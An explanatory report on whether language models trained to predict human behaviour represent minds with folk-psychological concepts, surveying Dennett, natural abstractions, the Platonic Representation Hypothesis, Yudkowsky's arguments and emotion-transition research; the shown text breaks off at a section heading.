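# Would a model trained to predict people represent human minds as people do?

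## The question and three possible answers

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Suppose the model is given "She looked in the drawer, but he had moved the keys" and must predict the next sentence. She might call out to ask where he put them, or try the hook by the door. She probably won't take the keys out of the drawer and drive off. A human reader judges which continuations are likely using facts the sentence doesn't state: she wanted the keys, she expected to find them in the drawer, and nobody had told her that he had moved them.

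The model also has to get from one sentence to the next, and what it stores about her along the way might resemble the human reader's account. It might instead be a better account, one that records what really makes people open drawers, which may not be wants and expectations at all. Or it might sort people in a way that suits the model's own limits and purposes and that no human would think of. The same question arises for any predictor, meaning any system trained or selected to forecast what people will say or do. Language models are convenient for studying it because they learn from an enormous record of what people have written, and researchers can inspect their internal workings.

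### What a language model does

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives the probability of each possible next token xᵢ given all the tokens before it. During training, an algorithm goes through a vast amount of text and adjusts the network's settings at each position so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. To produce a sentence, the software draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The network isn't told who "she" is or what keys are for. Andreas points out that the training text contains only its writers' words, with no direct evidence of their internal states.

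The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and transforms these lists layer by layer to produce its output. The numbers it computes for a particular text are its internal activity. The network's settings stay the same from one text to the next, so they must contain whatever it has learned about people in general. If the network also forms an account of this particular woman, that account is in the activity.

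*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the term "base model" for a network that has learned only to predict text. In one of its examples, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from the company Anthropic, completes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and David writes a lukewarm reference. The paper argues that generating this completion requires modelling the beliefs, intentions and desires of Linda, David and the story's implicit author. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether the model represents Linda and David using the same categories as a human reader would.

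The assistants most people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers reward helpful answers and discourage harmful ones. Given the sentence about the keys, a base model continues the story, while an assistant may ask whether the user would like help with the next paragraph. This difference matters for the question about concepts because post-training favours outputs for what they achieve, not only for how likely they are.

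### What it takes to represent something

"Representation" has a loose sense and several stricter ones. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four properties that an internal state may have in *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. The state may carry information about something, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format the rest of the system can work with, and the system may actually use it. In the loosest sense, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

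Information here means mutual information, for which *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the standard formula, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X) is the average surprise in observing X, and H(X|Y) is the surprise that remains once Y is known. If the woman knows that he has moved the keys in exactly half of a set of stories about the drawer, then whether she knows has one bit of surprise, like a coin toss. A network state that always takes one value when she knows and another when she doesn't removes all of that surprise, so it carries one bit about her knowledge, while a state that varies independently of her knowledge carries none.

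Yetman requires more than this, and illustrates why with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink the printer had, but someone navigating with it doesn't use the information about the ink. The map represents the streets because its user can exploit the information it carries about them, because doing so makes navigation reliable even when conditions change a little, and because the map plays a causal part in the navigation. From here on, "representation" has this stricter sense of an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses to produce its output. In the keys story, it would be a state that differs according to whether the woman knows about the move, and altering it would change the model's next sentence so that she goes straight to the new hiding place.

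Researchers look for the information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read it from the network's activity. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes on a board-game model that classified each of the sixty-four squares as black, white or blank. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activity and watch the output, which is called steering.

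The stricter sense also allows a representation to be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a person who puts on glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, then reaches left for an object on the right. Her visual system carries as much information about the object as anyone's, so correlation alone gives no reason to call its state a misrepresentation. Folk psychology may be mistaken about people in places, and we can ask whether a model has copied those mistakes only if the model's states can be wrong.

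Some critics hold that language models only memorise and look up sequences of words. If they were right, there would be little to say about how the model represents the woman at the drawer. Yetman argues that memorisation and lookup fail to explain some of the models' behaviour, and that representations partly drive it.

### Folk psychology and two accounts of how people use it

Folk psychology is the everyday scheme people use to explain one another in terms of beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. The essay *Folk psychology and Alexa* quotes the philosopher Paul Churchland's description of this scheme as a prescientific framework that all normally socialised humans use to understand, predict, explain and manipulate behaviour. He counted pain, suspicion, memory and sympathy among its concepts. Churchland doubted that a science of the mind would have any use for these concepts, though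 he did not deny that people need them in daily life.

Philosophers and psychologists call the ability to work out other people's mental states mindreading, or theory of mind, and they have two main accounts of it. According to the theory account, people understand minds by applying a body of general principles, as scientists do with other hidden causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) sets out what this minimally requires. The mindreader must attribute attitudes, such as wanting and believing, and their contents, such as the keys being in the drawer. The mindreader must also grasp how attitudes fit together, so that wanting the keys and believing they are in the drawer lead to opening it. Defenders of the account disagree about where the principles come from. Some think that people are born with them, at least in outline. Others compare the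 child to a scientist who revises a theory in light of evidence and adds the idea of a false belief at around age four.

The rival account is mental simulation, in which people predict someone else by running their own minds as if in that person's place. *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), from the same encyclopedia, gives the example of a chess player who predicts an opponent's next move by imagining sitting on the other side of the board, deciding what to do given the opponent's supposed beliefs and goals, and attributing that decision to the opponent. A reader of the keys story would imagine opening the drawer, finding no keys, and wondering what to do. On this account, the reader doesn't need general knowledge about what makes people act, because they can use their own mind to generate the prediction.

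How far a language model could be a simulator depends on how simulation is defined. Some philosophers define it as reuse, in which a mechanism whose main job is something else, such as making one's own decisions, runs again on pretended inputs. A base model fits this definition badly, because it has never had to find keys itself and predicting text is already its main job. The encyclopedia entry describes an imaginary character, Rosanna the Super-Reasoner, who pictures a yellow banana by reasoning from detailed knowledge of how vision works, without using her own visual system. A base model that predicted people well would seem closer to Rosanna than to the chess player, though its knowledge need not take the form of principles anyone could write down.

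### The three answers

If the model forms folk-psychological representations, its categories match those of everyday psychology. While it processes the sentence about the keys, one part of its activity represents her desire for them and another represents her belief that they were in the drawer, and the two combine as they would in a human reader's account. The model also shares folk psychology's errors. If people see intention too readily in what others do, the model would too readily continue the story as if he had hidden the keys on purpose.

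An accurate non-folk representation would track what really drives behaviour where folk psychology does not. Perhaps she opened the drawer out of habit, with no real belief about the keys, and the best guide to her next move is the strength of the habit and how much of a hurry she is in. This would not surprise some philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the theory account describes Daniel Dennett's view that talk of beliefs and desires is a quick and rough method of prediction, and that beliefs and desires are about as real as centres of gravity. On such views, anyone who wants the true causes of behaviour must look to a mature cognitive science. A network with enough data might conceivably find some of those causes first.

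The folk-psychological and the accurate answer can be very hard to tell apart in fiction. If the woman is a character in a novel, she has no brain and no habits, and the causes of what she does next lie in the novelist. An accurate account of the novelist would have to include the novelist's own folk psychology, because that determines how the character behaves. Records of what real people did, such as their choices in an experiment, separate the two answers better.

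Finally, predictor-relative representations would depend on the predictor's own capacity, possible actions or goals. A small network might use a single state for a woman who never knew where the keys were, one who has forgotten and one who has been deceived, because all three tend to do the same thing next and the network has no spare capacity to distinguish them. A household robot might class her as a person about to ask it for help, whatever she believes, because nothing else about her changes what the robot should do. Such a category describes an affordance, something that a thing or person allows a particular agent to do. Baker and colleagues illustrate the general point with a rat in a maze, which has no use for the texture of the walls while it looks for food but can use it when it looks for a place to climb out. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this with a philosophical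 tradition on which the content of a state depends on both what produces it and what the system is set up to do with it. Two systems with the same evidence about the woman could then represent different things.

A single model could mix these kinds, using human categories for beliefs, for example, and its own for moods. The current dispute dates to June 2024, when the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, differ mainly over whether an AI's internal concepts would match human ones. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some match for purely predictive concepts, such as the electron, and a growing mismatch for concepts that involve the AI's possible actions or its own internals.

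### What "human-like" can mean

Calling a model's concepts "human-like" can mean that they match what people believe about minds or that they match how minds work. Where people are wrong about themselves, the concepts cannot match both. In a 2001 article discussed in *Folk psychology and Alexa*, Persson, Laaksolahti and Lönnqvist, who designed artificial characters, wanted software that gives an impression of social intelligence. They concluded that it needs to model "the folk-theory reasoning, not the real thing". In this report's terms, they wanted folk-psychological representations rather than accurate ones.

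"Human-like" can also describe how a model reaches its predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that language models match human performance on static tests of mindreading, but that there is only limited evidence of a match in the underlying representations and mechanisms. It adds that how humans read minds is still debated. A comparison of mechanisms therefore lacks an agreed human standard, and looking inside the model is also difficult.

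### Representing a state of mind and having one

A reader can follow the story without wanting any keys. A model could likewise hold the human concept of anger, apply it to the woman at the right moment and predict her words from it, without being angry. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that…". To continue it, a model needs some idea of what else a person with this opinion is likely to think, but it doesn't need to hold the opinion itself. Because the people who wrote its training text contradict one another, Andreas sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode any belief on such a matter.

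*Are language models rational?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A belief is defective if it is false, but the standard for a language model's internal states is how well they help to model the training text, which a false state may do perfectly well. On this argument, a model could represent the world, and the people who write about it, without having any beliefs of its own.

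Assistants blur the distinction somewhat. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts that respond to the emotions of characters in a text and also influence what the assistant does. Anthropic's summary for general readers compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. People are thought to do nearly the reverse when they simulate other minds, using the machinery for their own mental states to represent someone else's. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and stress that these do not imply subjective experience. However, in a study by Colombatto and Fleming, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, most of a representative sample of Americans attributed at least some conscious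 experience to ChatGPT. Whether those respondents are right does not affect where a model draws the line between anger and disappointment, so researchers can compare that line with the human one without settling the question.

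## Arguments that predicting people leads to human concepts of mind

Four arguments suggest that a good predictor of people will come to represent beliefs, desires and emotions. The first is based on the resources prediction requires, the second on what different learners have in common, the third on people's habit of describing themselves in folk terms, and the fourth on where the human concepts came from. They do not all support the same answer. An argument that the predictor will learn the real causes of people's behavior implies that it will learn folk psychology only if folk psychology is right about those causes.

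### Compression

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. One can work out its physical make-up and apply the laws of physics. One can assume it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. Or one can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and wants. Dennett calls this last method the intentional stance. People use it on one another all the time, usually without noticing.

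Dennett takes up an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick to show that the method picks out something real. In it, Martians are such good physicists that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle. They watch a stockbroker decide to order 500 shares in General Motors, and they predict how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But the broker could have moved his fingers differently, or a colleague with a different voice could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market. All these physically different events are ways of ordering 500 shares, and Dennett argues that Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern, however accurate their physics. If the broker's telephone failed, someone who knew that he wanted the shares would expect him to find another telephone, while the Martians would have to start their calculation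 again.

Dennett then has a Martian and a human compete. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she tells him to bring wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same, but only after many calculations, including how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human knows nothing about the junction, so her success looks like magic to the Martian.

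Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses a black-and-white picture of 900 dots to show how a pattern can shorten a description. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If each row is ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, with a few stray dots, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the full list. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

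Dennett applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer, and so can play chess. Predicting its next move from the rule means following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, while someone who treats the arrangement as a chess player only has to work out a good move. He thinks the difference in effort is just as large with people, since anyone can predict that a man will duck if a brick comes at him, but nobody could do it by tracing photons to his eye and signals along his nerves.

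Applied to trained predictors, this argument rests on three premises. First, a predictor has limited memory and computing power. Second, beliefs and desires describe much of human behaviour far more briefly than the physical details do. Third, training favours predictors that use such shorter descriptions. If all three hold, a predictor of people should come to represent beliefs and desires.

One reply is that a predictor with more capacity needs less compression. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that, for AI in general, unfamiliar abstractions may predict better than human ones, and that the extra computation they require matters less as systems become more advanced. Dennett faced a similar challenge from Churchland, who expected neuroscience to find a far better pattern than folk psychology. Dennett accepts that a finer level of description must explain more of what folk psychology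 treats as noise, but he doubts that it would be worth the extra effort.

His answer works well against physics, since no computer we can foresee will track the photons from every brick. It works less well against an intermediate scheme, such as a few thousand statistical types of situation and person, finer than beliefs and much coarser than neurons. A person could never keep so many types in mind, but a large network might. Dennett only offers to bet against a better general-purpose scheme and doesn't call one impossible.

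Larger networks might not use their extra room in this way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that deep networks favour simple fits to their data, and that larger networks do so more strongly. If that is right, even a huge model could settle on a compact account of people. However, a fit that is simple for a network may not be simple for a person, and a fit that ignores real differences between people will make the network's predictions less accurate in training.

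A further problem is that the same behaviour can contain more than one pattern that a predictor could use to compress it. Dennett imagines two people betting on the same series, Jones with a simple rule that makes many errors and Brown with a complicated rule that makes fewer. Both get rich. He then imagines two people interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but one predicts that she will kill herself and the other doesn't, and over the years they are right about equally often. Dennett holds that there may be no fact about which of them has found her real beliefs. So even if every predictor must compress, two predictors could compress the same person differently.

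The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later book by Dennett, cites a proof by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield about predictors that get everything the past can offer about the future while storing as little as possible. Such a predictor must group together all past histories that leave the same odds for what comes next, and this grouping is unique apart from cases of probability zero. Folk psychology doesn't meet that standard, because it gives up accuracy to stay simple. For a predictor with unlimited capacity and data, the proof would therefore favour an accurate account of people, which would be folk-psychological only if the unique grouping happened to match the categories of belief and desire.

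Dennett also argues that the Martians can't be entirely without our concepts. A Martian who bets with a human treats that human as someone who believes the prediction and wants to win. More generally, Dennett thinks that beings who observe, theorise and communicate must see themselves as having beliefs and desires, so the Martians might fail to apply these concepts to us but couldn't lack them. This argument may apply to an AI agent that negotiates with people, but it is hard to see how it applies to a base model, which has no opponent to bet against.

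### Convergence of different learners

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world's structure favours certain summaries, that human concepts mostly correspond to these, and that very different minds will therefore arrive at roughly the same ones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he says that if the hypothesis holds, most human concepts can be translated faithfully into a powerful AI's internal terms, and the translation isn't very long. He gives Yudkowsky's opposing view a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent.

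Wentworth's usual example is a gas. After a short time, its energy, volume and number of particles contain all the information anyone can use to predict it, because chaotic collisions have wiped out the rest. This is a fact about the gas, so it would also be true for an alien observer.

He makes the idea precise with what he calls a natural latent. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as the temperature behind two thermometer readings. Call it Λ, and call the observed parts of the system X₁ to Xₙ. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

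- Once Λ is known, the parts give no further information about one another: P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) ≈ P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- Anyone can recover Λ from any single part: H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≈ 0 for every i, where H is the remaining surprise.

Temperature meets both conditions for two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium. Knowing the temperature makes the details of one region useless for predicting the other, and a thermometer in either region is enough to measure the temperature.

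Two learners who each find a natural latent have therefore stored the same information, though they may label it differently. If Λ and Λ′ both meet the conditions exactly, then X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, yet each alone determines Λ′. Two independent quantities can't both determine a third unless it has only one possible value. So Λ determines Λ′, and by the same reasoning Λ′ determines Λ.

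The mathematics doesn't establish that any particular human concept is a natural latent, and beliefs are a doubtful case. In the example of the woman looking for her keys, the parts could be the drawer she opens, the direction she looks in and what she says. Her belief about the keys doesn't make these independent, because being in a hurry also affects all of them. Nor can an observer recover the belief from one part, since she may have opened the drawer for some scissors. Lasting features of a person are better candidates, because almost any week of her life would reveal her native language, and many weeks would reveal a long-standing ambition. The argument therefore supports concepts of character and enduring desire more than concepts of momentary belief.

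Huh and colleagues offer evidence of convergence in actual networks. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality, which pictures and texts both partly reflect. To measure how similar two models are, the researchers give both the same items and list the k items that each model places closest to each item. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all items. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks resembled one another more. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models resembled the vision models more closely.

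"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests several reasons why different networks might come to represent the world in similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and networks tend towards simple fits. The paper also gives a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description, each of which identifies the event. Certain networks learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. In the idealised world, such a network makes the similarity of a and b equal, up to a constant, to log [P(a | b) / P(a)], which measures how much more likely a is when b is nearby. This quantity is the same for pictures as for words because no information is lost between event and observation.

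The similarity in real networks is modest. The highest score between language and vision models was 0.16, which means that the best-matching models shared, on average, between one and two of each item's ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives the score expected by chance. For any one pair of layers, unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of items. With the ten neighbours and 1,024 picture-caption pairs of the original set-up, that is about 0.01, or a tenth of a neighbour per item.

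Gröger and colleagues also showed that some of the apparent convergence was an artefact. Wider networks score higher on some measures by chance, and deeper ones have more layers in which to find a good match. To correct for both in 204 pairs of vision and language models, they shuffled the items so that pictures and captions no longer matched, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above that level. On a measure that compares the whole arrangement of items, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure that compares nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Capable models therefore increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but there is little sign that they agree on the distances. If the same were true of concepts of mind, a model could place anger next to resentment, as people do, but draw the boundary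 between them in a different place than people do.

Other critics ask what the networks are converging on, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus. It adds that the models alone probably can't explain the similarity, because a representation depends on both the network and the data researchers feed into it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* warns that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation.

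Even if we accept the results for pictures and words, they carry over poorly to minds. A photo and a caption can each provide information about the same dog, but no camera records beliefs. Huh and colleagues give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of something easy to write and hard to show in an image. Their mathematical argument also requires that an observation identify the event behind it, but either a contented person or a furious one may say "I'm fine". They expect representations to be similar only to the extent that the two sources share information. With language models, the sources are hardly separate, since people wrote the text using folk psychology. Two such models could represent minds similarly merely because they learned from the same authors.

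The evidence is better for colour, where photographs support the findings from text. Huh and colleagues report that language models arrange colours much as human vision does, and that counting which colours occur together in photographs gives roughly the same arrangement. Brain recordings might provide a similar check for mental states. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity as a third reflection of reality alongside pictures and text, and argues that larger and more competent models should resemble brains more if the hypothesis is right. But a match between a model and the brain of someone reading a story could come from shared grammar or subject matter, without any shared concept of belief.

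Predicting people often means predicting how they will respond to something, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that whether the hypothesis extends to the effects of actions is largely unexplored. Developers also often try to imitate human reasoning, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

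### People act on their own folk psychology

The discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* contains an argument that doesn't depend on folk psychology being true. Yudkowsky had called human values a heavily reflective concept, one that depends on the internals of the mind that has it. One participant granted that human values depend on human internals, but argued that predictions about anything closely tied to human behaviour also depend on those internals. An efficient predictor should therefore represent people's values fairly explicitly. Another participant objected that people often pursue things very different from the values they profess.

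Lucius Bushnaq answered that the professed values matter anyway, because people use them to model themselves, and these self-models affect what they say and do. He compared this with predicting students' mistakes on a mathematics problem, which is easier for someone who knows the correct answer, even if few students reach it. Similarly, a predictor can better forecast someone's fumbling attempts to explain what they value if it represents what they are trying to describe. On this argument, a good predictor must represent whatever influences behaviour, so it needs the folk terms people use to describe themselves, including those that are false.

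But a predictor can represent a theory that people hold without using it to understand them. Dennett mentions astrology as a method of prediction that doesn't work. Yet if a couple postpone their wedding because of a horoscope, anyone who wants to predict the date needs to know what the horoscope said, though they don't need to believe that the planets affected the wedding. Similarly, a model could predict that the woman will say "I thought they were in the drawer" because people explain themselves that way, while representing her opening the drawer as a habit. Its account of her would be accurate without relying on folk psychology, which it would represent only as a theory she holds.

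This distinction may matter less in practice for a language model, because it mostly has to predict words written by people who were usually describing themselves and others in folk terms. A model trained to predict eye movements or purchases would benefit much less from representing those terms.

Some philosophers go further and argue that folk psychology partly makes people fit its descriptions. Dennett notes that language often forces us to state a desire more exactly than we felt it, and that someone who has asked for a particular thing then has a reason to want exactly that thing, to stay consistent with what they said. In *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007), Victoria McGeer argues more generally that people who learn to ascribe beliefs and intentions also learn to live up to them. A woman who says she intends to come on Tuesday gives others a standard to hold her to.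 She will usually try to meet it, so ascribing that intention to her predicts her behavior better than it otherwise would. In *Mindshaping* (2013), Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that imitation, teaching and pressure to conform make members of a community alike enough to predict, and that reading one another's minds depends on this shaping.

If they are right, folk psychology is more accurate about people than it would be about creatures who had never heard of it. The horoscope comparison is then too harsh, because people try to act as their declared intentions require, while planets don't move to suit a horoscope. The effect has limits. People can often keep a promise, but they can't decide not to blush, and their habits may survive many sincere intentions to change them. People shaped by a community also acquire that community's concepts. Dennett allows that two cultures might ascribe quite different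 beliefs to the same person, so a predictor that learned from both might need more than one folk psychology.

### The human concepts may come from prediction

If people formed concepts of mental states by learning to predict one another, a different learner with the same task might form similar ones. The psychologists Mark Thornton and Diana Tamir have gathered evidence for the premise of this argument. They start from the fact that mental states follow one another in regular ways, so knowing what someone feels now helps predict what they will feel next.

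*Mental Models Accurately Predict Emotion Transitions* (2017) used three existing data sets, in which people had repeatedly reported their emotions in daily life, to calculate how often each emotion was followed by each of the others. Other participants then rated how likely these changes were, and their ratings tracked the real frequencies closely. A further study with about two million emotion reports from a website gave the same result. Participants' ratings drew on general features of the emotions, such as whether they are pleasant, but these features didn't fully explain the ratings' accuracy, so people seemed to know something about the sequences themselves.

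That study doesn't establish whether the concepts or the knowledge of sequences came first. Thornton, Rmus and colleagues tested this in *Transition Dynamics Shape Mental State Concepts* (2023), with nine behavioural experiments and about 1,400 participants. They controlled how often participants saw one mental state follow another, then asked how similar the states were. Participants judged two states to be more alike when one often followed the other. The best description of their judgements treated mental states as points in a space, where the distance between two points reflects how likely a person is to move from one state to the other. In three further experiments, the researchers trained artificial neural networks to predict real sequences of human mental states. The networks came to organise the states along the same dimensions that people use, although they weren't trained to do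 so.

This is the most direct evidence for any of the four arguments, because prediction produced a human-like arrangement of states in a system that isn't human. But the networks were trained on sequences of states that people had already named. They learned how those states relate, such as that anger is closer to frustration than to joy, but were given the categories themselves. A predictor trained on raw behaviour or text must also learn where one state ends and the next begins, and it could divide the same behaviour into states that have no names in any language.

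This objection is weaker for a language model, because its training text is full of emotion words and much of what it has left to learn is how the concepts are arranged. Researchers can also look inside the model and compare that arrangement with human judgements. However, if concepts reflect the sequences a learner sees, a language model's concepts will reflect the sequences people write about. Jealousy may lead to murder far more often in crime novels than in life, so a model trained on a great many crime novels could place the two closer together than someone who had only observed real people.

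## Arguments that a predictor's own needs would shape its concepts of people

Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth in June 2024 predicts which of an AI's concepts will match human ones by considering whether a concept depends on who is using it. Whether something is an electron is the same for everyone, but whether a suitcase is heavy depends on whether a child or a crane is lifting it.

### Yudkowsky's three grades

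Yudkowsky expects some overlap between an AI's concepts and people's in purely predictive concepts, such as the electron. He expects less in concepts about affordances and actions, presumably because an AI can do different things from a person. He expects the least in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on how the thinker itself works.

Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a feature of the external world, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to human effort. It might instead have categories for how well each of seven methods works on a problem, or only a general distinction between what it can and can't predict. Yudkowsky isn't confident even about this example, because "easy to understand" may be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart. He believes human values are also reflective, and thinks most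 people fail to notice when a concept is reflective because they mistake its boundary for one that exists in the world.

It isn't obvious where concepts of other people's minds belong in this scheme. A teacher who calls a proof easy is partly reporting on her own mind. For a machine that predicts which proofs she will call easy, her mind is part of the surroundings. The machine could learn what is easy for her from how long she takes, where she goes wrong and when she gives up, without making any effort of its own. One participant in the 2024 discussion argued similarly that a person could learn to predict what extraterrestrials value or find easy without using the machinery people use to reflect on themselves. Another gave the example of a couple who have had a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment. A priest may hold that they were never married, while their neighbours hold that they were.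 A predictor can learn what the priest and the neighbours will say without having a view on marriage.

Yudkowsky had made a much broader claim in 2022. *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, describes the AI's mind as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He applied this to GPT-3, an early large language model, and thought that little inside it would translate into comprehensible human thinking even if researchers could read its numbers. This earlier claim doesn't allow for degrees and makes no exception for electrons. A participant in the 2024 discussion wondered whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind. He hadn't announced any change, and his comment in that discussion may just be more careful than the 2022 essay, which he described as a rant.

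The 2024 version is easier to defend. Another participant pointed out that an AI that shared no concepts with people couldn't learn about electrons from their books, because it would understand neither the words nor the equations. It would have to redo much of science by experiment. Language models do learn from books, so some of their concepts must be close enough to human ones for that to work.

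### The missing template

People often wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a guess at why. Our ancestors needed to predict friends and rivals, whose brains were complicated but much like their own, so they could use their own brains as templates. Evolution therefore gave them a way to think as if they had someone else's preferences and knowledge. We wince because this pretence isn't fully separate from our own feelings.

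A neural network doesn't have this shortcut when training begins, and must learn from examples how to model people, who are unlike it. It has no toes or pain signals, so it can't discover that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. Nor can it predict what people will find funny by checking what it finds funny.

The argument depends on the simulation account of mindreading, which holds that we understand other people by reproducing their mental processes in our own minds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, to work out what makes other people tick, "we just do the ticking for them". A network that can't reproduce those processes must store information about them instead.

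That difference in method doesn't by itself show that the categories will differ. The argument also has to assume that some human categories get their boundaries from the shared machinery. People may class a stubbed toe, a burn and a migraine together as pain because all three feel bad in a similar way. A predictor that saw only behaviour would observe someone hopping, someone holding a hand under cold water and someone lying in a dark room, and might never group them. This is a real possibility for a predictor trained on video, but it is less plausible for a language model, because people write that all three hurt.

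Churchland (1981) argues in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* that a Martian with a very different psychology could justly ascribe the usual mental states to people by applying the principles of folk psychology to their behaviour, without generalising from its own case. If he is right, a network could have the human concepts of mind without having a humanlike mind. However, his Martian already has the principles, whereas a network must work them out or learn them from what people write.

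A network that starts without a template might also acquire something like one in training. Some philosophers say that one mental state simulates another if the first resembles the second in significant respects and, by doing so, fulfils one of its own functions. Susan Hurley objected that this definition would include a state produced entirely from stored information about how vision works, which is what the rival theory account describes. The same breadth would allow the definition to cover trained networks. Training could give a network states whose function is to resemble those of the person it is predicting, and these would be simulations provided that they counted as mental states at all.

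People often predict a system's behavior by methods the system doesn't use. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023) gives the example of someone working out in their head what a Python program will print. The person doesn't translate the program into machine instructions and execute them one at a time, as a computer does. The essay also raises the question of whether a language model trained by aliens on their own internet would think more like the aliens or more like our language models. If the template argument is right about method, the two models should work more like each other than like the beings they predict. But their categories could still be very different, because one would be trained on text about human jealousy and the other on text about whatever the aliens feel.

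Commenting on the essay, a reader listed more than a dozen studies comparing language models with human brains as evidence that the models aren't very alien. The essay's author replied that these studies concern the parts of the brain that process language, not human thinking as a whole. This limits what the studies can show about concepts of mind, but it isn't evidence that the models' concepts are strange.

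### The actress and the drunks

Another page in the same supplement, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, describes an imaginary actress, excellent at her work, who learns to predict every drunk in a bar as an individual. She wouldn't become drunk by doing this, and if she did, her predictions would get worse because she might confuse a drunk Alice with a drunk Carol. Someone adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would therefore learn to avoid changes that made her drunk. Similarly, a network that predicts people's accounts of psychedelic trips shouldn't start to reason like someone on drugs, because it might then expect an English speaker to continue in Chinese.

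This is a good argument that predicting a state doesn't require being in it. It doesn't show whether the actress has the ordinary concept of drunkenness, because she could stay sober whichever categories she used. She might class the drinkers as most people would, as sober, tipsy or drunk. She might predict their behavior better by estimating how much alcohol is in each person's blood and how used to it they are. Or she might sort them by how they affect her own work, with one category for people likely to heckle her.

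If anything, the example suggests that the actress needs a detailed concept of drunkenness, because she has to know how drink changes Alice's speech in particular. Yet the supplement concludes that whatever lies behind a language model's human mask isn't very human-like at all. The example gives some support for this as a claim about what the model feels, but as a claim about the model's concepts, its support must come from the missing template. A footnote connects the example to that template by noting that a human actress may draw on anger she has felt, while a language model has no such experience.

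A more direct argument about concepts, on the same page, is that efficient reasoning about an uncertain event often keeps track of many possibilities, which a detailed simulation of the event does not. Someone predicting what the woman at the drawer will do has to allow that she never knew about the move, has forgotten it, or knows and is only pretending to look. A network state that gives each possibility a weight is unlike the single belief a reader would usually attribute to her, but all three possibilities are still about what she knows and intends. Combining folk-psychological descriptions doesn't take the network beyond folk psychology unless it tracks some possibilities that people would describe in other terms or couldn't describe at all.

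### Predicting people and copying their reasoning

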